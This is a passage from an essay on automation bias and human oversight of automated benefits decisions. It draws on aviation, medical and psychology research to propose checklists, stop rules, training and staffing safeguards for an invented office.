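Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) tested a checklist of possible diagnoses and a general de-biasing checklist with 188 medical students in *Effects of the Use of Differential Diagnosis Checklist and General De-biasing Checklist on Diagnostic Performance in Comparison to Intuitive Diagnosis*. The diagnosis checklist improved diagnoses in difficult cases, while the general one brought no improvement. O'Sullivan and Schofield's SLOW prompts, also general, had no measurable benefit for doctors.

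A specific list helps only if it contains the right answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Differential Diagnosis Checklists Reduce Diagnostic Error Differentially* by giving 90 advanced medical students six computer-based cases. Students without a checklist diagnosed 49% of the cases correctly. With a list of 17 possible diagnoses that included the right one, students got 75% right. When the list left out the right diagnosis, they got 43% right, which was not significantly worse than having no list.

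A specific checklist for the benefits office would name the mistakes the system is known to make, such as treating a back payment as regular income. The items could come from the second readers' findings and the pre-mortem. Staff would probably find more of the listed kinds of error, but they might pay less attention to a mistake that nobody had thought of.

### The checklist that pointed to the wrong engine

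An electronic checklist can itself cause automation bias. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied airline crews in a flight simulator who had to decide whether to shut down an engine. The checklist led crews towards shutting down one engine because of a fire warning, although other instruments indicated that the other engine was more badly damaged.

The simulator had two electronic versions of the checklist and a paper one. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) explains that one electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items complete by itself. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 75% of crews with the self-completing version shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

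These percentages are weak evidence. Only twelve crews took part, four with each type of checklist, so the comparison is between three crews out of four and one out of four. If the checklist had made no difference, and four of the eight crews being compared were going to make the mistake anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time.

Mosier and colleagues conclude that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its display of the system's state instead of looking at the system itself. This explanation is plausible despite the small numbers. They had the same concern about asking crews to carry out emergency steps from memory. Either way, crews can act quickly without first examining the instruments.

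Electronic checklists also have advantages over paper ones. Boorman's (2001) paper on Boeing's version lists errors that the software can prevent, such as following the wrong branch of a procedure or forgetting a step postponed until landing. Degani and Wiener describe an earlier simulator experiment in which crews made fewer errors but took longer with a computer checklist that sensed the aircraft's state than with a paper one.

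Software can keep a caseworker's place when the phone rings and remind her of postponed items. But it shouldn't fill in the income figure or mark the income item as complete, because the figure would then come from the system that made the recommendation, and the check would repeat any mistake the system had made.

### A checklist for the benefits office

The left-hand column of the table below is a checklist an office might easily write. The middle column replaces each item with an observation that the caseworker can make only by opening a document.

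| Bad version | Better version | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Income checked ☐ | Write the total pay on each of the last three payslips | A single high month that the system treated as normal |
| Unusual payments considered ☐ | If one month differs from the others by more than 10%, copy the line on the payslip that explains it | A back payment or bonus that the system counted as regular income |
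| Savings within limit ☐ | Write the balance on the latest bank statement and the limit in the current rules | An outdated savings limit |
| Housing costs verified ☐ | Write the monthly rent in the tenancy agreement and the page where it appears | A misread tenancy agreement |
| File up to date ☐ | Write the dates of the newest document and of the recommendation | A document that arrived after the system had made its recommendation |
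| Recommendation critically assessed ☐ | Name the document that most strongly contradicts this decision, and copy the relevant figure or sentence | A mistake that the other items do not cover |

For the claimant with €2,400 in March, the first answer would be "€1,300, €2,400, €1,300". The caseworker can't write those figures without seeing that March was unusual. The second answer might be "arrears January–February". With the bad version, she could tick both boxes after reading only the system's summary.

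The last item is the only one aimed at anchoring, because it makes her look for contrary evidence even if the first five answers support the decision. If she finds none, she should write "none" and list the documents she read. Otherwise she may invent a weak objection to fill the space. On files where she already answers the three questions, this item can replace the first of them.

The reviewer should fill in the checklist after reaching a provisional decision but before any letter goes out. The screen should hide the system's figures until she has entered hers, so that she can't copy them. Income comes first because it is the most common source of error in the invented office. Six items seems a reasonable maximum. Whenever someone proposes a seventh after a complaint, the office should ask which existing item has caught the fewest errors.

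Written answers also let the office verify that caseworkers did the checks. If a caseworker enters €2,400 for all three months, the second reader can tell that she did not look at the February payslip. A ticked box would look the same whether or not she had read the payslip.

### Testing both versions

The office can compare the two checklists by assigning files at random to the bad version, the better version or no checklist. If it instead introduced a checklist and compared the catch rate with the baseline week, it would repeat the weakness of the first surgical study. Seeding 15 errors a week for 15 weeks would give each group 75 errors.

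If the better list really raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, a comparison of this size would show a statistically significant difference about three times in four. It would detect a rise from 60% to 70% only about one time in four, so the office shouldn't abandon a checklist just because the difference falls short of significance. Some caseworkers may also read payslips more carefully on all their files after using the better list, which would make the list look less effective than it is.

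The seeds should include mistakes that no specific item covers, such as a childcare cost entered twice. Otherwise the test would resemble a medical experiment in which the right diagnosis was always on the list. Results like these are possible:

| Group | Caught, of 50 seeds covered by a specific item | Caught, of 25 other seeds | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 30 | 15 | 60% |
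| Bad version | 31 | 15 | 61% |
| Better version | 45 | 12 | 76% |

The better version's 76% catch rate depends on the mix of seeds, two-thirds of which were of the kinds it covers. If half of the system's real errors were of those kinds, staff would catch 90% of those and 48% of the rest, or 69% overall. That is 4 or 5 more errors a week than the 30 they catch now. The small drop on the other seeds, from 15 to 12, could easily be chance, but a larger one would suggest that staff were reading for the list and ignoring the rest of the file.

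Second readers should also count wrong overrides in each group, and the office should time the work. At two minutes a file, the better version would take about 33 hours a week on all 1,000 files. On the 400 low-confidence files, which contain 44 of the 50 errors, it would take about 13 hours and catch about 4 more errors, if staff improve as much on those files as on the rest.

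## Contingency plans and stop rules

A stop rule is a condition fixed in advance that triggers a named action, such as suspending an automated system. A checklist can help a caseworker find the error in one file, but if a benefits system starts making three times as many errors as usual, someone has to decide to stop using it, and by then the whole office will have planned its work around it. A stop rule also needs a contingency plan, so that staff know how to decide claims while the system is suspended.

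### Why people carry on with a failing plan

Suppose the office has no stop rule and the system's errors rise gradually after the April rule change. A second reader who checks 100 recommendations a week usually finds about 5 errors. One week she finds 7, but a count at least that high happens by chance nearly one week in four. The next week she finds 8, but she is new to the job and may be strict. The week after, she finds 9, but the supplier has promised an update on Friday. In January, the manager would have said that 9 was too many, but now he compares it with the previous week's 8 and keeps using the system.

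Aviation researchers call this plan continuation. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) examined 37 accidents to which crew behaviour had contributed. Poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them, often because the crew kept to their original plan when conditions suggested that another course was safer. According to *Plan Continuation Bias*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, almost 75% of those decision errors involved continuing with the original plan.

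Orasanu and Martin suggest four reasons why flight crews continue with a plan they should change. Conditions often worsen gradually and the signs are ambiguous, so a crew that expects to land needs a lot of evidence to change its mind. Crews underestimate a risk they have taken before without harm. Safety can conflict with arriving on time, and the benefit of arriving on time is certain while the loss from continuing is only possible. Under stress, people find it harder to think through the consequences. A diversion also costs money, and a captain will find that cost hard to justify while the evidence is unclear.

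These reasons come from accidents. As Orasanu and Martin acknowledge, nobody knows how often crews continued in similar conditions and landed safely, so the accidents can't show how dangerous continuing usually is. But the reasons do suggest why people should choose the limit beforehand. In January, the manager has no backlog to worry about and no earlier decision to defend. He can also consider all the possible error counts at once, whereas in April he sees them one at a time, each only slightly worse than the last.

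### The unstable approach

Airline pilots have a stop rule for landing. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside certain limits below a set height, for example too fast, descending too quickly or off the correct path. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the crew abandon the landing and climb away, usually to try again.

Pilots seldom follow this rule. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

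To find out why, the Foundation commissioned a survey of 2,340 pilots, described in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). Each pilot recalled either a go-around or an unstable approach that had continued to landing. If a pilot had experienced both in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about. The table compares these pilots' average ratings.

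| Rating | Continued to land | Went around |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 2.36 | 4.20 |
| The instability influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.57 | 2.98 |
| Experience influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Pressure from peers influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Pressure from the company influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.25 | 1.27 |
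| It was the right decision (1 to 6) | 3.51 | 5.74 |

Pilots who continued mostly thought they could manage the situation, and they named their experience as the strongest influence. They felt slightly more peer pressure than pilots who went around did, but hardly any pressure from the company. Colleagues may also have encouraged go-arounds. Among all the pilots who described a go-around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described continuing.

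The random choice made the two groups of pilots comparable, but not their approaches. Those who went around had more often met wind shear (20% versus 13%) or been unable to see well enough (19% versus 10%), so some of the pilots who continued were probably right that their approach was less dangerous. The events were also about three years old on average, and a pilot who knows that a landing ended safely may remember it as less risky than it seemed at the time.

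Blajev and Curtis also report that pilots who continued considered their company's limits unrealistic. The evidence for this is mixed. Their agreement with company policy averaged 4.24 on a six-point scale, almost the same as the 4.29 for pilots who went around. But when asked for their own limits, many pilots gave more lenient ones than the usual rules. They thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet and that pilots could still correct its speed or rate of descent at about 500 feet, whereas the Foundation's guidelines require a stable approach by 1,000 feet when pilots are flying by instruments.

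Managers knew little about the problem. Of 128 airline managers who completed a separate survey, only 54 estimated how often their own crews followed the go-around policy, and their average estimate was 34%. Blajev and Curtis could not check the true rate at each airline, but the industry's rate was 3%, so many of the estimates were probably far too high. Nine in ten managers worked for airlines that collected the relevant flight data. But many airlines had set their software to report an approach only if it broke more than one limit, even though their pilots were supposed to go around after breaking one.

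### Proposed remedies

Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts that tell the crew when an approach is unstable, and suggest these could be the most effective single remedy. An alert doesn't depend on a pilot's sense of the risk or on a junior pilot's willingness to contradict the captain. They also want pilots to announce at fixed points whether the approach is stable. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence could mean that all is well, that nobody noticed a problem, or that someone noticed one but was afraid to say so.

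Managers should set a target for how often crews follow the policy, and discuss every unstable landing with the crew without punishing them. The limits should also match the danger more closely. For example, an airline might normally require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway. The crew would have to agree to the exception before descending, so that they could not make one up in the last few seconds.

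These were proposals, and the Foundation planned to test its new guidelines before adopting them. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews followed the policy nearly all the time. If those unverified reports are accurate, low compliance isn't inevitable.

### If-then plans

The go-around policy has the form "if this happens, do that". Psychologists call a personal plan like this an implementation intention, and such plans usually help people do what they mean to do. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a normal curve, the average person with such a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

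*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) later combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. An effect of 0.27 puts the average planner ahead of only about 61% of people without a plan. The effect was larger when plans used the if-then format, when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan.

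Most research on these plans concerns starting or continuing something. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, studied whether such plans also help people stop. In one experiment, 183 people in Hamburg chose a strategy for a general knowledge test and justified their choice, which tends to make people more committed to it. Some then planned to switch strategy if they received disappointing feedback. Others planned to think about how the strategy had been going. The rest had only the general goal of using the best strategy, or no goal. During the test, all were told they were doing badly.

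Both kinds of plan made people more likely to change strategy if they had also been doing badly just before the feedback. If they had been doing well, only the plan to switch kept the rate of strategy changes high. In a further experiment, time pressure made the plan to switch more effective, but not the plan to reflect.

Reflection can sometimes be the better choice. A person who has been doing well may be right to treat one bad result as a fluke, and Henderson and colleagues expected that the plan to switch would make people less flexible. But a rule such as "hold a meeting if errors reach 10" would give the benefits manager another chance to explain the errors away. The office can instead reflect when it sets the threshold, by working out how often a fluke would trigger a suspension.

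Two differences may explain why if-then plans succeeded in experiments while pilots neglect the go-around policy. People in the experiments usually made a plan for a goal of their own, whereas an airline writes the policy for its pilots, some of whom disagree with the limits. Go-arounds are also rare, so pilots have few chances to practise the response. Nobody has compared the two directly, but these differences give the office a reason to involve its caseworkers in setting the threshold and to rehearse a suspension before it needs one.

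### The parts of a stop rule

A usable stop rule has six parts. The table sets them out for a landing and for the invented office.

| Part | Unstable approach | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sign | Speed, rate of descent, path and settings for landing | Wrong recommendations in a random 100 each week |
| Threshold | Any one outside its limit below the set height | 10 or more |
| Named person | The captain or the pilot flying, depending on the airline | The quality manager, or the policy officer when she is away |
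| Action | Abandon the landing and climb | Hide all recommendations from caseworkers the same day |
| Fallback | Make another approach or divert | Decide claims by hand, the most urgent first |
| Condition for restarting | The new approach is stable | The office has investigated the errors, and a fresh sample of 200 contains no more than 15 |

The warning sign has to come from the system's recommendations before caseworkers correct them. Suppose the system's error rate triples from 5% to 15%, while caseworkers still catch 60% of its errors and overturn 3.2% of its correct recommendations. A sample of 100 recommendations would then contain about 15 errors instead of 5. A sample of 100 final decisions would contain only about 9 errors instead of 5, because the caseworkers' corrections would hide much of the increase.

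The named person needs the authority to suspend the system without asking anyone. The operations manager would be a poor choice because she also has to answer for the number of closed files. Orasanu and Martin found this kind of conflict among flight crews. Someone should also record whether a suspension followed each time the count reached 10. Otherwise the office might not know how often its rule is followed, just as the airline managers didn't know how often crews followed their policy.

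The written rule should include any exceptions. For example, if at least 8 of 10 errors involve the savings limit, the office might suspend the system only for claims from people with savings. The rule should also cover events that trigger a suspension without waiting for the tenth error, such as the supplier admitting that the software still applies last year's limit.

During a suspension, the software can keep producing recommendations for the second reader to use in the restart test, without showing them to caseworkers. A system that is back to its normal 5% error rate has about a 96% chance of passing, which means making no more than 15 errors in 200. One that still makes 10% errors has about a 14% chance, and one at 15% would almost never pass. The office also has to investigate the original errors, because a system that passes by luck could still contain the fault that caused them.

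### Choosing the threshold

If each recommendation has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of finding 10 or more in a sample of 100 is

P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed over k = 0 to 9

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k files out of 100. At the normal error rate, p = 0.05, the chance of 9 or fewer errors is 0.972, so the rule triggers a suspension by chance in 2.8% of weeks. At p = 0.15, the chance of 9 or fewer errors is 0.055, so the rule triggers a suspension in 94% of weeks.

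To estimate the effects of other thresholds, suppose a claim takes 20 minutes to decide by hand and 5 minutes to review with a recommendation. Caseworkers would then need 83 hours to review 1,000 claims with recommendations and 333 hours to decide them all by hand. If they postpone other work, they can find 200 hours a week for claims, so in a week without the system they can decide 600 and the other 400 have to wait. The table assumes that each unnecessary suspension lasts a week.

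| Suspend at | Unnecessary suspensions a year | Claims they delay in a year | Chance of suspension in a week at 10% errors | Chance of suspension in a week at 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 6.7 | about 2,700 | 79% | 99% |
| 10 errors | 1.5 | about 590 | 55% | 94% |
| 12 errors | 0.2 | about 90 | 30% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold to 8 would hardly improve the office's response to a tripled error rate, but would delay about 2,100 more claims a year. Staff who had seen six false alarms in a year might also start to ignore the rule. Raising the threshold to 12 would avoid most false alarms, but the office would take more than three weeks on average to react to a doubled error rate, compared with less than two weeks at a threshold of 10.

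Counting errors over a longer period can detect a smaller rise. The office could also add up the errors every four weeks and suspend the system at 30 or more in 400. At the normal error rate, this would suspend the system by chance in about 2% of four-week periods, compared with about 96% at a 10% error rate. The four-week count would also help with the gradual rise in the April example, where the weekly counts of 7, 8 and 9 never reached 10. They add up to 24, so 6 more errors in the fourth week would suspend the system.

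Errors are often not independent, because one misread rule can affect dozens of files at once. Weekly counts may therefore vary more than the formula predicts and cause more false alarms. The office can check this by counting errors in 100 random recommendations each week of the ten-week acceptance test. If the counts average 5 but range from 1 to 12, it should investigate the causes before choosing a threshold.

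### A fallback that staff have practised

Stopping can also be dangerous. Crews told Blajev and Curtis that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. In a separate review of 64 go-arounds that featured in accident or incident reports, the go-around itself created a risk in 43. These cases were not a random sample, so they don't measure how often go-arounds go wrong. Blajev and Curtis conclude that crews should go around only when continuing would be more dangerous, and that training should cover more of the situations in which a go-around can begin.

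If the system's error rate reaches 15% and the office's staff go on reviewing its recommendations as before, they will send out about 87 wrong decisions a week. Suspending the system reduces that number only if staff make fewer errors deciding cases by hand.

| Arrangement for the week | Claims decided | Wrong decisions | Claims that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the system at 15% errors | 1,000 | 87 | 0 |
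| Decide every claim by hand in 12 minutes, 90% of them correctly | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Decide claims by hand in 20 minutes, 99% of them correctly | 600 | 6 | 400 |

If staff hurry through all 1,000 claims and are right 90% of the time, like the caseworker who skims, the suspension makes things worse. If they spend 20 minutes on each, they make far fewer mistakes, but some claimants wait longer for money they may need for rent. The fallback plan should therefore specify which claims come first, such as those from people with no other income, and whether the office can make provisional payments to the other claimants.

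The stop rule also depends on having enough staff. Because reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes only 83 hours, a manager may be tempted to cut the time available for claims from 200 hours to 100. If the system were then suspended, staff could decide only 300 claims a week, and 700 would wait. The manager would have a strong reason to ignore the tenth error, so the cut could make the stop rule ineffective even if its wording stayed the same. Some of the remaining staff might also never have decided a claim without the system, and others could lose the skill.

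The office can check how accurately caseworkers decide claims by hand by giving them 50 ordinary claims a month, chosen at random and shared among the whole team. This would take about 17 hours a month. A second reader would typically find about 5 wrong decisions if staff are right 90% of the time, and usually none or one if they are right 99% of the time. The office could also use the results to keep its estimate of the basic miss rate up to date.

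Once or twice a year, the quality manager should carry out the whole plan for a day, with the recommendations switched off for everyone. The office might discover that the letter template accepts only figures from the system, or that the deputy doesn't have permission to suspend the system. If staff decide fewer than about 91% of claims correctly by hand, suspending the system at a 15% error rate would increase the share of wrong decisions. The office would then need to improve the fallback before relying on the stop rule.

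## Training, warnings and accountability

Besides giving a caseworker a new screen, a checklist or a stop rule, an office can train her, warn her about the system's errors or make her answer for her decisions. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That seems right if "prevented" means eliminated, but some kinds of training have reduced the bias considerably.

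### Hearing about failures and meeting them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared two ways of preparing people for a system's failures. They had 24 engineering students, one later excluded, run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenters gave these students feedback on which faults they had detected.

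In the test, the aid worked properly for nine faults and stayed silent during the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, after the first group had also experienced a failure, the figures were 22% and 18%. Each group had only about ten students with usable results, so the percentages are rough, but the first gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

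The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with silent alarms had not taught them to check diagnoses. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong one. But they did not look at the system any more often while the aid was reporting no problem. A benefits office that trains its staff only on wrong payment amounts therefore shouldn't expect them to notice a document that the system never processed.

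Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, repeated the comparison for wrong diagnoses with 88 students. They told all the students to always cross-check the aid. The aid gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier error, 9 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final one made no significant difference, but because only 11 students followed it in total, the experiment could easily have missed some fading of the early error's effect.

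Reichenbach and colleagues explain the difference by what people learn from using the system. Each correct recommendation makes them trust it a little more and check it a little less, and they keep checking less because nothing bad happens. This experience works against a warning given at the start, whereas a failure is part of the experience. After an early failure, the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for those who had not experienced a failure.

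People do not seem to lack general doubt about automated aids. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Seeing an aid fail may help because it also shows people what kind of mistake to expect and which reading reveals it. That would explain why the benefit did not carry over from alarms that failed to sound to wrong diagnoses.

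More checking would not have prevented every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not looked at all the readings they needed. Another 4 had looked at them but could not correctly recall what they showed, and 1 knew that they contradicted the aid. Training that only persuades caseworkers to open more documents would not help those who, like these 4 students, look at the evidence but cannot recall it correctly. Copying the figures from the payslips, as the checklist requires, might help them more.

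The participants were students, and the sessions lasted no more than a few hours, so the experiments can't show whether one day of training still affects a caseworker months later.

### Physicians with a course in AI

Training people to recognise automation bias and the errors it causes has had partial success. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

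Qazi and colleagues studied physicians who had taken a more general 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, copied by MedPath, describes these as subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

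Physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed recommendations. These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the three cases where they appeared.

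Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so leaving the choice to them did not protect them. People may ask for advice mainly when they are unsure, as Kokje and colleagues' participants seem to have done, which is also when they are least able to recognize bad advice.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that it was not enough but can't show whether it helped. Every group also worked with recommendations. Part of the gap therefore reflects help that the physicians with flawed advice never received, and the trial can't show whether they would have done better with no advice at all.

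*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since reported the results of the registered trial of a nudge for physicians mentioned earlier. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

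The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because it showed physicians which cases to examine, but it is also another automated cue. If the benefits office added a traffic light and the other models misread a back payment the same way the system did, a green light would give the caseworker one more reason to accept the mistake.

### What a warning can do

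A warning takes far less time than a 20-hour course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings on students and members of the public. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on 10, all with the same 60–40 split of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those 10 images.

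| Experiment and warning | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 29% | 20% | not tested |
| 2: AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 30% | 17% | not tested |
| 3: the same general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The group that read "20% wrong" did better on average than the group told about accuracy, but the difference was not significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people given no information, and only on the second half of the misleading images. Warned participants did about as well as the others on the images where the AI was right, so the warnings did not seem to make people override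 correct answers, at least in such an easy task.

In the third experiment, the general warning that had nearly halved errors in the second made no significant difference while people had the AI's advice. Even with the warning, people made eight times as many errors on these images as those who worked alone. Vicente and Matute suggest that more extensive or more noticeable measures may be necessary.

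People can estimate fairly accurately how often an AI is wrong and still follow its mistakes. In the first experiment, participants who received no information guessed afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed more of the wrong advice than any other group. On this evidence, the awareness of automation bias that the AI Act calls for would by itself protect claimants only a little. The office could still put "about 1 in 20 recommendations is wrong" on its screen, because adding the message costs almost nothing.

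### Accountability for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, held some students accountable for their performance on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. But in a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect.

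Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. The researchers looked for this link only after the main comparison had shown no effect, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment may also have added little accountability because the pilots were already used to answering for their flying. A caseworker whose decisions nobody examines unless a claimant appeals may be more like the students than the pilots.

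It matters what the reviewer is accountable for. Managers at the invented office currently count closed files, so she is accountable for speed. If they held her accountable for missed errors, they would also have to count wrong overrides, and her score on seeded errors would still depend mostly on luck.

The office could instead choose one of her decisions at random each week and ask her to explain it to a colleague using the documents, before either of them knows whether it was right. This would reward careful reading even when the decision turns out to be wrong. It would be unfair, and probably pointless, if she has only forty seconds to review each file.

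### Two people on one file

Organisations often respond to a serious mistake by requiring a second person to sign off. When Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions.

Each person may also work less hard. Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found that people tend to put less effort into a joint task than into the same task alone, though the drop is smaller when others can identify each person's contribution. Few of these tasks resembled supervising a system, but a caseworker could easily leave reading the payslips to the colleague who sees the file next, while that colleague assumes the caseworker has already read them.

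Suppose the office has two caseworkers review every file, and a correction by either one stands. If each catches 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 42 of the 50. If each relaxes and catches only 40%, they will catch 32. If each catches about 37%, they will catch about 30, the same number that one caseworker catches now.

Even with the best of these results, the two caseworkers would wrongly overturn about 59 correct recommendations a week between them if each did so at the present rate of 3.2%. With the 8 errors they both missed, the office would send out 67 wrong decisions instead of 50, so it would do better to keep the second readers. The first caseworker can't count on them to correct her, because she doesn't know which accepted files they will read.

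### Losing the skill to decide alone

Training also has to preserve the skills caseworkers already have. Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator who takes over from automation needs more skill than average, because something is probably wrong with the process and fixing it takes unusual actions. But operators get less practice when the automation works better.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland. They measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, when they used AI for only some patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of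 the 648 patients examined without it. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and they had no comparison centres that went without it. Other changes between the two periods, such as in the patients' risk or the number of examinations per day, could explain some or all of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may have been as capable as before but less attentive without the prompts they had come to expect. The result for patients would be the same, but attention might return after a few days without the AI, whereas practice would help restore lost skill.

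In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute also found that the AI's influence persisted after they switched it off. On the kind of image that the AI had always got wrong, people who had used it without a warning made errors 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had never used it. People who had read the warning made errors 15% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Some people had apparently adopted the AI's mistake as their own rule. If the same happens at the benefits office, caseworkers could go on treating back payments as regular income after the stop rule has suspended the system.

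### A plan for the benefits office

Suppose the invented office has ten caseworkers. Before the ten-week test, each spends half a day on 40 closed files, 8 of which contain a wrong recommendation, the same share of failures as in Bahner and colleagues' training. Practice with one kind of failure may not help with another, so the 8 include wrong refusals, wrong payments, an outdated savings limit and documents that the system never processed. Some of the other 32 recommendations look odd but are right, so that staff also practise accepting good ones. Staff learn the correct answer after each file.

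Seeded errors can then serve as regular refreshers. Fifteen a week would give each caseworker about three every two weeks. If the software tells her after each one whether she caught it, she will learn of about one miss every two weeks at the present catch rate. The office should give this feedback during the ten-week test only if it intends to continue it afterwards, because the feedback could itself raise the catch rate.

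To maintain their skills, the caseworkers take turns deciding claims without recommendations, each doing 60 claims this way one week in ten. This takes 20 hours, compared with 5 with the system, so it adds 15 hours of work a week for the office. These claims can also replace the separate monthly set of 50 that tests the fallback, if a second reader checks a random 50 of the roughly 260 claims that staff decide by hand each month. New caseworkers start by deciding claims by hand so that they learn the skill before using the system.

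| Part of the plan | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Practice files with several kinds of failure | Experiments by Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues, on students and within a single session |
| Feedback on seeded errors | The same experiments, but nobody has tested whether repeated failures keep people checking for months |
| Error rate on the screen | Vicente and Matute's first experiment, though their general warning had mixed results |
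| Explaining one random decision a week | Accountability reduced students' errors but not pilots'; the weekly explanation is untested |
| Second readings of a random sample instead of a second signature | Crews did no better than individuals; the benefit of an unpredictable check is an inference |
| One week in ten without the system | Bainbridge's argument and the colonoscopy study; the interval is a guess |

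The office can test the training by giving it to five caseworkers immediately and to the other five ten weeks later. Each group would receive about 75 seeded errors during those ten weeks. With only five people in a group, one unusually careful caseworker could distort the comparison, so the office should measure how much each person's catch rate changes from her own baseline.

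## Supervising many decisions and AI agents

Even a trained caseworker needs time to look at the file. The benefits office has so far allowed five minutes for each of its 1,000 weekly recommendations, or about 83 hours a week. Cutting the time to 30 seconds each would reduce the total to about 8 hours, but a manager who counts closed files might notice only the time saved, and not whether caseworkers still had enough time to look at each file.

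### What a caseworker can verify in 30 seconds

| Time per file | Hours for 1,000 files | What the caseworker can verify |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 | Whether the income, savings and rent in the documents match the figures behind the recommendation |
| 1 minute | 17 | One figure against one document |
| 30 seconds | 8 | Whether the recommendation fits the system's own summary of the claim |

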